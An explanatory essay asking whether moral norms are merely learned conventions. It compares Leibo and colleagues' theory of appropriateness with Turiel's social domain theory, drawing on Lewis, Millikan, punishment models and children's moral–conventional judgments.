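# Are all norms learned conventions? The theory of appropriateness and the moral–conventional distinction

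## Norms, conventions and equilibria

The moral–conventional distinction is the idea that people treat moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, as different in kind from conventions, such as rules about dress. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, when Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began asking young children about both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the prototypes in that work are one child hitting another and a child wearing pajamas to school, and most children react differently to such cases by their fourth birthday. Turiel concluded that morality and convention are separate domains of thought. Other researchers look for one explanation for all social rules. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, trace norms in general to learned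 patterns of approval and disapproval, and offer no separate mechanism for moral ones. Conventionalism, in this debate, is the view that moral rules persist in the same way as other social rules and differ from them only in degree.

Suppose a school forbids both hitting and wearing pajamas in class. Teachers enforce both rules, and classmates also object when a pupil breaks either, but hitting brings the heavier punishment. A conventionalist may say that this is more or less the only difference, and that pupils feel more strongly about hitting because the people around them have always reacted more strongly to it. Turiel's side points out that if the school dropped both rules, a blow would still hurt as much as before, while wearing pajamas would no longer be an offence.

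The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions typically keep in place. A sanction is any act or remark that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown or a piece of gossip to imprisonment. Leibo and colleagues use "norm" more narrowly, for behaviour encouraged by a pattern of sanctioning that is conventional among strangers in a large group. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Convention has at least two rival definitions, and the choice between them affects what it would mean to call morality conventional.

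### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

The older definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how people can share a convention that nobody ever agreed on. Language was the hard case, since people without a language could hardly have agreed on what their words would mean. His answer used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

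Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they block each other or crash, and each gets 0. The numbers are illustrative. The first figure in each cell is driver A's payoff.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

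When both drivers keep left, they are in equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would see their payoff fall from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. Nothing in the table makes one equilibrium better than the other.

On a road with many drivers, each driver's choice of side depends on what they expect the others to do. If a share *p* of the others keep right, a driver can expect a payoff of *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left, so keeping right is better whenever *p* is above one half. If nine in ten keep right, the payoffs are 0.9 and 0.1. Each driver who keeps right for this reason gives others more evidence that people keep right, so the pattern sustains itself. An even split is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because a slight lean to either side gives everyone a reason to choose that side.

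Lewis built his definition out of this kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in five clauses, all of which must be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. For keeping right, the clauses come to this:

1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
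4. Everyone prefers that everyone keep right, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that everyone keep left, provided that at least all but one did.

The fourth clause requires more than an ordinary equilibrium, in which I want to keep right given what you do. It also requires that I want you to keep right. The fifth clause makes the convention arbitrary, because some other pattern would have served.

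The rule against hitting fails the fifth clause of Lewis's definition. In a school where nearly everyone hit, few pupils would want the last peaceful one to join in. The pajama rule does not fit the definition well either. The philosopher Wayne Davis has objected to Lewis that fashions do not solve coordination problems, since people do not usually care how others dress. A pupil who comes to class in a sweater loses nothing if a classmate comes in pajamas. Lewis's definition suits driving and money much better than dress codes, so it does not sort the two school rules as one would expect, with the pajama rule as a convention and the hitting rule as something else.

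Philosophers have criticized almost every other part of the definition as well. Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though hardly anyone still sends them. The first clause rules this out. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people with a single language who believe, for religious reasons, that no other language is possible. He argued that their language is still conventional, and that its arbitrariness depends on their situation rather than their beliefs. Burge's case also bears on morality, because people can be mistakenly certain that a rule could not have been otherwise. Their certainty alone therefore does not show that the rule is not a convention.

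Lewis also explained how conventions come to be backed by sanctions. Once people drive on the right, each driver knows that the others expect and prefer him to do the same. A driver who keeps left acts against their preferences and his own, and the others will tend to respond with punishment, reproach or distrust. Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could follow a Lewis convention without regarding it as a norm or doing anything to enforce it.

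### Conventions as copied precedents

In 1998, nearly thirty years after Lewis, the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a much simpler definition in *Language Conventions Made Simple*. She defines conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly because of the weight of precedent, rather than, for example, because they are intrinsically better than the alternatives at doing some job. The weight of precedent is the influence that past instances of a behaviour have on whether people repeat it. People reproduce a pattern when they take its form from a source, so that a different source would have led to a different copy. They can do this through imitation or instruction, or by adapting their own behaviour to what others already do.

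On Millikan's account, drivers keep right because earlier drivers did and taught others to, and they would keep left if the precedents had been on the left. Lewis agrees that the driving side is a convention, but he defines conventions by people's current preferences and expectations. Millikan defines them by their history of copying, and requires neither general conformity nor knowledge of anyone's preferences. The legal scholar Marcin Matczak (2022), in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*, sums up the difference by saying that general obedience is what makes a convention work for Lewis, whereas for Millikan people generally obey a convention because it works. Thank-you notes are a convention for Millikan even if few people send them, so long as those people copy the practice from others. Dressing for school is also a convention, whether or not pupils care what their classmates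 wear.

Leibo and colleagues take their definition of convention from Millikan rather than defining conventions as equilibria, partly because an equilibrium theory requires the modeller to specify payoffs. They object that this means reducing much of social life to a few numbers, usually with little to constrain the choice, and that a small change in the order of those numbers may alter the result dramatically. They still expect established conventions to be stable. When everyone around a driver keeps right, all the precedents favour keeping right, and one person who starts keeping left adds only a weak precedent for the left.

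The word "partly" in Millikan's definition allows a rule to be conventional to some extent. Schools may ban hitting because earlier schools did, and also because the ban prevents injuries. Precedent probably explains more of the pajama rule. Other philosophers have reached a similar position starting from Lewis's account. Cailin O'Connor, who measures how arbitrary an outcome is by how likely it was to emerge, expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. This gives conventionalists, who also speak of differences of degree, less support than it seems to, because how much a rule owes to precedent is separate from how strongly people enforce it. Heavy fines for driving on the left don't make a country's choice of side any less arbitrary.

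Millikan's conventions are also not yet norms. As Matczak notes, people can depart from many of them without any sanction. A copied habit needs something more to become a rule that people hold one another to, and the usual candidate is punishment.

### How punishment can hold almost any rule in place

Suppose that obeying a rule costs a person an amount *c*. For the pajama rule this might be the bother of getting dressed, and for the hitting rule the satisfaction that an angry child gives up. Suppose also that *n* people observe any breach, that each of them punishes it with probability *q*, and that each punishment takes *s* away from the offender. On average *nq* of the observers will punish, so a breach costs the offender *nqs*. A person who weighs only these two amounts will obey when

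*nqs* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* = 2, *n* = 10, *q* = 0.3 and *s* = 1. The expected penalty is 10 × 0.3 × 1 = 3, which is more than *c*, so obeying is the better choice. If *q* fell to 0.2, the expected penalty would equal *c*. If *q* fell to 0.1, the expected penalty would be 1, and breaking the rule would be the better choice.

The inequality does not include the harm that a breach does to other people. A punch might do 20 units of damage to its victim and wearing pajamas might do none, but if *c* is the same, the rules against them need the same amount of punishment. The inequality could equally hold for a rule that required pajamas, or for one that required pupils to join in tormenting a newcomer. If eleven pupils obey a useless rule, each losing 2, the group loses 22 every time and gains nothing, yet none of them can do better by being the only one to break it.

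This assumes that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but they usually do. A child who scolds a classmate may lose a friend. Suppose each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5. An observer now does better to leave the punishing to somebody else, and if all the observers do so, *q* drops to zero and people no longer gain by obeying. Henrich and Boyd (2001) raise this as an objection to the common view that the threat of punishment explains large-scale cooperation. People who punish defectors provide a public good, and those who cooperate without punishing can exploit them.

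A penalty for failing to punish can make punishing the better choice. Suppose that nine other observers notice when someone lets a breach pass, that each reproaches that person with probability 0.2, and that the person loses 0.5 per reproach. Letting the breach pass now brings an average loss of 9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for punishing it. Observers therefore do better by punishing, so *q* rises from 0.3 toward 1, and the expected penalty for the original breach rises from 3 toward 10.

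Enforcing a norm this way seems to require an endless series of punishers, since someone must also punish the people who fail to reproach the non-punishers. The series ends if everyone follows a single strategy of obeying the rule and punishing anyone who has not done their part, including their part in punishing. Punishing is also less of a burden than it looks, because it is needed only when someone breaks the rule. If each of ten classmates slips once in a hundred days, a child who punishes every slip loses 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 a day, compared with 2 a day from obeying. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, used this asymmetry to explain how punishment that leaves the punisher worse off could evolve in large groups. In existing models, altruistic cooperation among non-relatives remained stable only in small groups.

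The same class has a second equilibrium, in which nobody obeys and nobody punishes. A child who began to punish alone would lose 0.5 each time and change nothing, because an offender would lose only 1 by being punished but 2 by obeying. Obeying becomes the better choice only when at least three pupils reliably punish. This looks much like the road example, in that there are two stable patterns and only history selects between them. But here pupils coordinate on what to punish, so the pajama rule need not solve any coordination problem about clothes.

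The general result comes from Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, members of a group interact repeatedly and can punish individual offenders, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. In many earlier models, people could respond to a defector only by ceasing to cooperate, which also hurt everyone else in the group. Followers of what Boyd and Richerson called moralistic strategies cooperate, punish those who do not, and punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, other strategies cannot displace a moralistic strategy once it is common. Such a strategy can enforce any behaviour that disadvantages the individual, whether or not the group benefits.

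The penalty for failing to punish matters here. Henrich and Boyd also report the 1992 paper's finding that punishment that privately benefits the punisher may increase at first but cannot rise above a modest frequency.

This mathematical result removes one argument against conventionalism, because it means that how firmly a society upholds a rule is no evidence that breaking the rule hurts anybody. But the result only concerns stability. It doesn't explain how the first few people come to punish violations of a rule, or which of the many rules that could be stable a society will actually have. Researchers have since studied part of that question using artificial agents that learn to punish.

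It also treats obedience as a calculation, but people may obey a rule simply because it seems the right thing to do. Players routinely cooperate even in games they have been told are anonymous and will be played only once. *c* and *nqs* cannot fully explain this, although a long history of sanctions may have made cooperation a habit.

### Where harm could still enter

Harm may affect the quantities in the inequality, even though it is not one of them. Most simply, people may be more willing to punish when they see someone get hurt. If ten classmates each punish hitting with probability 0.6 and wearing pajamas with probability 0.1, with *c* still at 2 and *s* at 1, the expected penalties are 6 and 1. Only the first exceeds *c*, so the rule against hitting holds and the pajama rule collapses unless the teachers enforce it. Harm might also lower *c*, since a child who feels sorry for the victim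 gives up less by not hitting.

A conventionalist can accept all of this but must still explain why harm moves the observers. If the sight of an injured child would move them even if they had learned nothing from other people's approval and disapproval, then at least one of the things that sustain the rule is not a convention. If they learned that response too, then harm is one more thing people have learned to notice through sanctions. The inequality is compatible with both possibilities, because it takes *q* as given.

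Whether a group's norms prevent harm could also determine whether the group survives. Imagine two groups of eleven, in each of which obeying a rule lowers the total payoff by 22 every round. Punishment may be equally stable in both, but if one group's rule also prevents injuries worth 60 and the other's prevents none, the first group gains 38 every round while the second loses 22. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, explore the hypothesis that cooperation persists because many people are disposed to punish violations of group-beneficial norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. If groups die out often enough, that disposition can spread, because the norms it upholds help groups survive.

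On this second route, nobody needs to understand what a rule is for. Rules against violence could become common all over the world because groups without them failed, while each child learned the local rules by watching what people punish. A dress code takes so little effort to follow that it would hardly affect whether a group survives, so we would expect pointless but easy rules to persist alongside the useful ones. Selection by group survival also need not favour rules that protect outsiders, or members whose suffering does not weaken the group.

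### Moral judgments and correct judgments

Suppose a child says hitting would be wrong even in a school that allowed it. We can ask whether this is a moral judgment or another kind, such as one about etiquette, prudence or law, and we can also ask whether it is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher William Frankena drew this distinction in 1967 by noting that "moral" has two opposites. Calling a judgment moral as opposed to non-moral classifies it, while calling it moral as opposed to immoral concerns whether it is true, justified or wise.

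Philosophers debated for decades what makes a rule moral, without agreeing. Some proposed that breaking a moral rule must bring social sanctions, such as reproach from neighbours or ostracism. By that test, a strict enough dress code might count as moral. Others required that moral rules apply to everyone in similar circumstances, or that they override all other considerations. Turiel borrowed from these proposals when he designed his questions for children, so his method can show only that a judgment is moral rather than conventional. According to the encyclopedia, psychologists sometimes write as if they had also shown the judgment to be true.

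Conventionalists can make the matching mistake. Punishment would stabilise a pointless rule as well as a good one, so showing that punishment keeps a rule in place doesn't show whether the rule is good. Some philosophers think convention also settles moral truth. Gilbert Harman argued that moral statements are true only relative to a society's conventions, so that infanticide may be horrific by one society's standards and acceptable by another's. An account of how rules persist does not entail this further claim. Even facts created by convention need not be relative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a society's conventions may make someone the owner of a house, and it is then simply true that she owns it.

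## Domain theory: moral rules and conventions as separate kinds of knowledge

Psychologists call Turiel's view social domain theory. He developed it with Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana, Melanie Killen and others. Its central claim is that children build their ideas of morality and convention separately, from different kinds of experience. Its original opponents were Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, psychologists who studied how moral reasoning develops.

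### What Turiel rejected

Piaget and Kohlberg thought that small children recognise only one kind of rule, the kind adults impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg believed that when children from about two and a half to six call an act wrong, they mean little more than that it is likely to be punished. Hitting and wearing pajamas to school would then seem much the same to them, since adults punish both. Kohlberg expected children to tell the two apart only later, as they gradually separated moral reasoning from other considerations.

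Turiel, who had been Kohlberg's student, began by studying the move from stage 4 to stage 5 in Kohlberg's sequence, when people are supposed to stop confusing morality with convention. In *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, Nucci and Turiel (2009) recall that they turned away from this scheme because learning to tell morality from convention did not explain the move, and children as young as four could already tell the two apart.

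Kohlberg's account of young children is fairly close to what a conventionalist might say about people of all ages. If four-year-olds already judge hitting differently from breaches of dress rules, conventionalists have to explain how children could learn that distinction from a few years of other people's approval and disapproval.

### How a child could work out that hitting is wrong

In Turiel's main example, a child at nursery school wants a swing that another child is using, so he pushes him off and hits him. Turiel argued that an onlooker can see that this is wrong without relying on a rule or an adult. She sees that the victim is in pain, and she knows from her own experience that pain is unpleasant. She considers why the attacker did it and whether his reason was good enough, then compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. She prefers the version in which nobody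 gets hurt, and concludes that people ought not to hit each other. She learns this even more directly if she is the victim.

If she saw a classmate in pajamas, nobody would be hurt, so she could learn that it is wrong only from a rule or from other people's reactions. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, an introduction from Nucci's website, makes the same point about how students address a college teacher. "Professor" is better or worse than "Ms." only because of the rules that people have agreed on.

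Psychologists call this kind of account constructivist. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, constructivists hold that moral views are neither inborn nor copied from parents. Nucci and Turiel complain that critics have mistaken them for nativists, who believe that moral knowledge is inborn, merely because they find the distinction in such young children. They reply that children have a great deal of social experience in their first few years.

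The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turiel's account does not explain how the onlooker knows which reasons for hitting are good enough, or why she prefers the outcome in which the victim is unharmed. It also does not explain how she gets from "it would be better if nobody got hurt" to "people ought not to hit each other", which does not logically follow. The unexplained preference matters most for the dispute with conventionalists, because Turiel's mechanism can start without sanctions only if children dislike seeing others in pain without having to learn this from other people's reactions.

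### The four domains

Turiel and Banas (2020) restate the theory in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*. In the moral domain, people think about welfare, justice and rights, and they apply their judgments everywhere, regardless of rules, authorities or common practice. In the conventional domain, people think about the shared ways of behaving that keep a social system running smoothly, such as table manners, greetings and forms of dress. They think these depend on rules and agreements, and accept that other schools or cultures may do things differently.

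The personal domain covers matters that people consider up to the individual, as long as no one else is harmed. Wearing pajamas to school breaks a convention, but many families would let the child decide whether to wear them at home all Sunday.

The prudential domain concerns harm to oneself. When children explain why it is wrong to touch a hot stove, they often say that the person who touches it will get burned. The stove burns whether or not there is a rule against touching it, so a child could sensibly say that touching it would be a bad idea even if the teacher allowed it. Domain theorists would not call that a moral judgment, so they must distinguish morality from other domains by who gets hurt as well as by independence from rules.

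Turiel's idea of convention differs from Lewis's and Millikan's. He drew mainly on the philosopher John Searle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literature that followed Lewis's book plays almost no role in domain theory. Turiel classifies a rule by how people think about it, while Millikan classifies it by how it spread. A school's ban on hitting could therefore be moral for Turiel and partly conventional for Millikan. Leibo and colleagues, who follow Millikan, can call a rule a "convention" without contradicting Turiel, even if he would call it moral.

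### An interview about hitting and an interview about pajamas

Turiel needed questions that would separate children's moral judgments from their conventional ones. He asked whether an act would be wrong in another place or at another time, to test whether a child applied a rule to everyone in similar circumstances. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had argued that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to their own desires or to the practices of an institution. Turiel therefore also asked whether the act would be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if someone in charge permitted it.

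The interviewer first tells the child a short story, such as one about a pupil who hits another for no reason, and later tells one about a pupil who comes to class in pajamas. The wording varies with the child's age. The answers below illustrate the pattern that domain theorists expect.

| Question | Hitting | Pajamas |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Would it be all right if the school had no rule about it? | No. | Yes. |
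| Would it be all right if the teacher said it was? | No. | Yes. |
| Would it be all right at a school in another country? | No. | Yes, if they do that there. |
| Why was it wrong? | It hurt him. | The school has a rule, and everyone else gets dressed. |

Children's real answers can be very close to this. MoralEdK12 reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy called John hit another child. She knew of a rule against hitting hard, but said that hitting would not be all right even without the rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." When some other children were noisy, she knew of a rule against that too, but thought the noise would be all right without it. Turiel and Banas quote a five-year-old boy who would not accept hitting even if the school permitted it, because hurting makes other people unhappy.

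Domain theorists call children's answers about rules, authorities and other places criterion judgments. If a child says an act is wrong, that authorities cannot make it right and that it would be wrong elsewhere too, the theorists score her judgment as moral. If she says the act is wrong but that authorities could permit it and it may be acceptable elsewhere, they score it as conventional. They sort her reasons separately. Harm, injustice and rights count as moral reasons, while custom, authority, social coordination and the risk of punishment count as conventional.

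The scoring has no category for a child who thinks that nobody could make an act permissible here but that people elsewhere are free to do it. It also leaves out how severely she would punish the offender. Smetana and her colleagues exclude punishment from the criteria because children think breaking any kind of rule is punishable. Boyd and Richerson's model supports that decision, since in it people may firmly enforce a rule that prevents no harm.

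### What happened in the preschools

In the best-known early study, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1978) observed real misbehaviour at ten preschools and interviewed children who had seen it. The children's views of the events as moral or conventional matched the researchers' classification in 83% of cases.

*Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976), a preliminary report on the first four schools, gives more detail. Two researchers visited each school for two 90-minute periods. The children were three to five years old. One researcher recorded what happened and how people responded, while the other questioned a child who had been watching. They counted the child's judgment as moral if she thought the act wrong with or without a rule, and as conventional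 if she thought it wrong only because of a rule. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then classified the events from the recorded descriptions. An event counted as moral if it resulted in an injury, a loss or some other injustice, and as conventional if it violated the social order, as when a child made a mess or jumped rope indoors.

At these four schools, judge and child agreed on 43 of 46 events, or 93%. Of the 98 events recorded there, 48 were moral and 50 conventional, so guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The lower figure for all ten schools is also well above half. However, the preliminary report describes a scoring method that uses only one of Turiel's criteria, dependence on a rule.

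The researchers also looked at what children could have learned from people's responses. Adults alone responded to 46 of the 50 breaches of convention, mostly by giving commands or asking for proper behaviour. In three of the other four cases, a child copied what an adult had done. Children responded to 82.5% of the moral events, nearly always as the victims, and often cried, shouted or hit back. In the full study, adults responded to moral events as often as children did.

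Adults reacted about equally strongly to moral and conventional events, with average intensity scores of 1.42 and 1.45. This counts against the simple conventionalist explanation that children take hitting more seriously than conventional violations because adults react to it more strongly.

But disapproval can vary in kind as well as strength. A victim who shouts or hits back also imposes a sanction, and children almost never reacted this way to a breach of convention. When adults responded to moral events, they mentioned the victim's injury, loss or feelings 85% of the time. Children could have learned from these responses which acts people object to on a victim's behalf, and which reasons to give an interviewer. The observations fit Turiel's account, but they don't show whether children infer that an act is wrong from the victim's distress or have learned to cite that distress as a reason.

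Many later studies found the same pattern in children's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Smetana's 1981 study among those that found it in participants from toddlers to adults. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* refers to more than 100 studies in which preschoolers showed some capacity for moral judgment. Children's behaviour supports it too. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* describes earlier experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a conventional one. They also enforced moral rules on members of other groups, but conventional rules only on members of their own.

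Not every study finds the distinction so early. In *No Fair!*, four-year-olds judged whether violations would be okay if the teacher allowed them. They said the act would still not be okay in 70% of their answers about moral violations and 64% of their answers about conventional ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Piaget and Kohlberg would have predicted roughly this result, but it concerns only authority and doesn't show how the children would have answered if the act happened somewhere else or if there were no rule against it.

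### Rules that come from God

Teachers are fairly weak authorities, and a child may suspect that they must also obey a higher rule. Devout children offer a harder test because they believe in an authority above all others. In *God's Word, Religious Rules*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other religious rules. They asked 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children similar questions. The moral rules concerned acts such as stealing and hitting, and the others concerned matters such as head coverings and work on the Sabbath.

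For each rule, the researchers asked whether religious authorities could change it, whether members of another religion without the rule could do the act, and whether the act would be wrong if God had said nothing about it. Kunzman's *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education* (2003) reports that over 90% of the children thought the moral offences would be wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. The children generally thought that outsiders need not follow the other religious rules and that those rules depended on God's word.

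Some of the children thought that religious authorities could not change the non-moral rules either, although God could. The Orthodox Jewish children often judged that a rule did not depend on authority but applied only within their own religion, which fits neither the moral nor the conventional pattern. A 1997 dissertation, *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development*, repeated the questions with 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents. Most of them again judged that typical moral rules applied to outsiders and did not depend on God's word.

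The researchers also asked 64 Dutch Reform Calvinist children whether God could make a harmful act right by commanding it. Nucci later concluded from his interviews with Christian and Jewish children that even deeply religious children judge moral issues by criteria independent of God's word.

Kunzman, an education scholar, thinks this goes too far. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, repeatedly said that stealing was wrong because God had forbidden it, but also said it would not be okay even if God had never mentioned it. Kunzman thinks this shows only that Sam can judge without a command, not what he would do if a command conflicted with his own judgment. Asking what would happen if God commanded murder does little to settle that question, because these children believe that God is good by definition. When an interviewer asked 17-year-old Faith whether killing would be all right if God were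 a different kind of God, she replied that this "changes the whole thing."

The children's reasons also varied more than their verdicts. About 75% of the Jewish children's justifications, but only 40% of the Mennonites', referred to the hurtful or unjust features of the acts. Kunzman suggests that many of the children had learned a principle from their religion and then used their own experience to confirm it. A conventionalist could say the same about principles that children learn from parents and teachers. The studies are still good evidence that children do not equate moral wrongness with breaking a religious rule, however they first learned that stealing is wrong.

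### Mixed acts and disagreements about facts

Many acts involve more than one domain. In Britain and the United States, people stand in line for movie tickets. This is a convention, since people in many other places do not line up, but the line also determines whose turn it is. Someone who pushes in breaks the convention and gains an unfair advantage over everyone behind him. Domain theorists expect people to weigh these considerations against each other, a process they call coordination. The result depends partly on which aspect of the act seems most important and partly on age, since adolescents tend to regard conventions as arbitrary.

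Agreement can sometimes remove the harm of an insult by changing what it means, but it does not make a fall less painful. In a 1995 study by Helwig, Hildebrandt and Turiel, which Turiel and Banas describe, children aged 6 to 11 heard about a game in which one player had to call another "stupid" to start a chase. Most thought this was acceptable in the game but wrong outside it. They also thought it wrong when a player meant to hurt someone who did not know the rules. None accepted a game that involved pushing people over, because someone might get hurt.

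Children also judge hitting differently depending on the circumstances. Nucci and Turiel interviewed children between 7 and 17, and nearly all of them thought unprovoked hitting was wrong. At least half at each age thought someone had a right to hit back in self-defence. But when the attacker was a child who could not control his emotions, 90% or more thought it would be wrong to hit back.

The same study included a story about a bus passenger who drops a $10 bill without noticing. Eight-year-olds generally treated keeping the money as theft. More than half of the 14-year-olds said the finder had a right to keep it, and one boy explained, "It is a free country." By 16 or 17, most again said the finder had no such right. Nucci and Turiel argue that younger adolescents treat the decision as a personal matter because they are unsure whether keeping the money really harms anyone, so how people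 classify an act depends on how they interpret it.

It can also depend on what they believe about the world. Orthodox Hindus whom Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed in India thought it seriously wrong for a son to eat chicken the day after his father's death, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel, Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts, because the Hindus believed the meal would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation. If Americans believed the same, they might condemn the meal too. Disputes about abortion can also depend on such beliefs, since many opponents appeal to harm to an unborn child.

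This reply is reasonable, but theorists can explain away almost any exception if they are always free to assume a hidden belief in harm. Researchers therefore need to ask people whether they think anyone gets hurt. Some have, and evidence from other cultures and from adults now casts some doubt on the link between harm and the moral pattern of answers.

### What domain theorists mean by "moral"

How much such evidence counts against the theory depends on the definition of morality. In 1977, Turiel defined it narrowly as justice. He and his colleagues later added rights and welfare, and some recent versions add fairness and equality. They describe this as a cycle in which a working definition guides experiments and the results help refine the definition.

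Audun Dahl, a psychologist at Cornell University, defends a definition of this kind in *What We Do When We Define Morality* (2023). He defines morality as obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness and justice, together with the reasoning, judgments, emotions and actions that arise from them. Without an explicit definition, he argues, researchers who seem to disagree about morality may be talking about different things. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy* also argues against defining morality as whatever people call "moral", because any action would then count as moral if some person or group labelled it so.

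Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Reply to Dahl*, consider Dahl's definition too narrow. Many people think it immoral to eat a taboo food or have sex with a sibling, for reasons other than justice or rights, and psychologists who adopt the definition may overlook these judgements. The three suggest that a general definition, if psychologists want one, might rest on the function of moral norms, which is to promote the interests of a larger group over those of a smaller one or an individual. In their example, a radical left-winger in twentieth-century Spain refuses to take off his hat as a religious procession passes. Believers who see this as an affront to God and the Church treat merely keeping a hat on as a moral offence. Smillie and Thielmann (2023), in *Defining and describing morality*, suggest combining the approaches, using Dahl's definition to identify moral phenomena and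 functional theories to explain them.

The choice of definition affects what the experiments can establish. Dahl's definition already says that morality concerns other people's welfare and rights, so the discovery would be that people treat rules about welfare and rights as independent of authority and local custom. If people treat a harmless taboo the same way, as some American students treated incest in a 1991 study by Turiel and his colleagues, a definition can keep the taboo out of the moral domain but cannot explain why people judge it as they judge moral rules. On the functional definition, a rule about hats might be moral too, which would leave conventionalists much less of a contrast to explain.

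### Where the two theories contradict each other

In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues hold that an act is inappropriate because people treat it as inappropriate, and that it would stop being so if they stopped. But the children in these studies say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if people somewhere else accepted it.

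Part of the disagreement is about words. A child could accept that nobody in some imaginary school would object to hitting, and that hitting would therefore be appropriate there in Leibo and colleagues' sense, while still insisting that it was wrong. Leibo and colleagues can also accept that people forbid hitting partly because of the harm it does, since in an earlier paper, from 2024, they left open the possibility that some norms are not arbitrary. But because they offer no separate mechanism for moral rules, they have to explain the child's insistence as something she learned from patterns of approval and disapproval. Turiel attributes it to her understanding of what hitting does to people.

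The interviews do not quite settle which explanation is right, because the changes the children imagine are too small. If a teacher permits hitting, the child who gets hit will still object, and parents may too. Asking about another country or religion comes closer to imagining a society in which nobody disapproves of hitting, but the children who answer have grown up among people who disapprove of it.

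## Views between the two

Leibo and colleagues claim that people learn every norm in the same way and that moral norms are not a separate kind, but one claim could be true without the other. Children might learn the rules against hitting and against pajamas through the same mental system and still have different reasons for obeying them. Someone could also reject Turiel's distinction without treating every norm as a convention, since inborn feelings could help some rules spread regardless of precedent.

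### One system for every norm

Sripada and Stich (2012; first published 2006), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, argue that people have innate mechanisms for acquiring norms but probably no innate norms. They use "norm" to mean a rule about what is required, permitted or forbidden that does not depend on any law or institution, and that people follow for its own sake.

The machinery has two parts. One part picks up signs that a norm prevails in the community and works out what it requires. The other stores the norm and makes the person want to follow it and to punish anyone who breaks it. Children cannot turn this process off, though it may fade after adolescence. A child raised among the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid hitting and even insults, would store rules against both. Among the Yanomamö of South America, who often settle conflicts by violence and admire bravado in fighting,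 the same child would store very different rules.

Sripada and Stich point to travellers who tip at a highway restaurant they will never revisit as evidence that people don't follow norms merely to gain something or avoid punishment. They also describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which 240 people played an investment game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units to keep or invest, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 80 × 0.4 = 32 units, but a player who invested nothing while the others invested everything got 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44.

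In one version, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone else. They played anonymously and changed groups after every round, so punishing someone could not earn them a reputation or better treatment from the offender later. Over six rounds, 84.3% of players punished at least once and 34.3% did so five times or more. People who want to punish offenders do not need the threat that kept observers punishing in the earlier classroom example.

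The experiment does not show that this desire is innate, because adults have had years to acquire it. Sripada and Stich argue that children who learn that hitting babies is wrong become angry with people who hit babies, though hardly anyone teaches them to be angry. But children often see others scold and punish offenders, as Nucci and Turiel's preschool observations show, so they could learn the anger by example.

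The database can hold rules about food, funerals and deference as well as rules about violence. Conventionalists can welcome this, because the system gives harm no special place. But Sripada and Stich leave open whether moral rules are special, and they describe three possibilities. Moral rules may be a genuine psychological category that overlaps with the contents of the database. Or people may call a rule moral because it resembles examples made familiar by Western religion and philosophy. Or every norm in the database may be moral, and people who think otherwise may be mistaken, as people once were in thinking that whales were fish.

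They also doubt the "Pac-Man thesis", their name for the idea that children absorb whatever norms surround them. Most societies forbid killing, assault and incest in some form, but the details differ greatly, and even the ban on incest has exceptions. In Roman Egypt, for example, brothers and sisters married openly. These exceptions are evidence against innate rules. However, some rules may appeal more to people's emotions or be easier to notice and remember, so that errors in copying tend to favor them.

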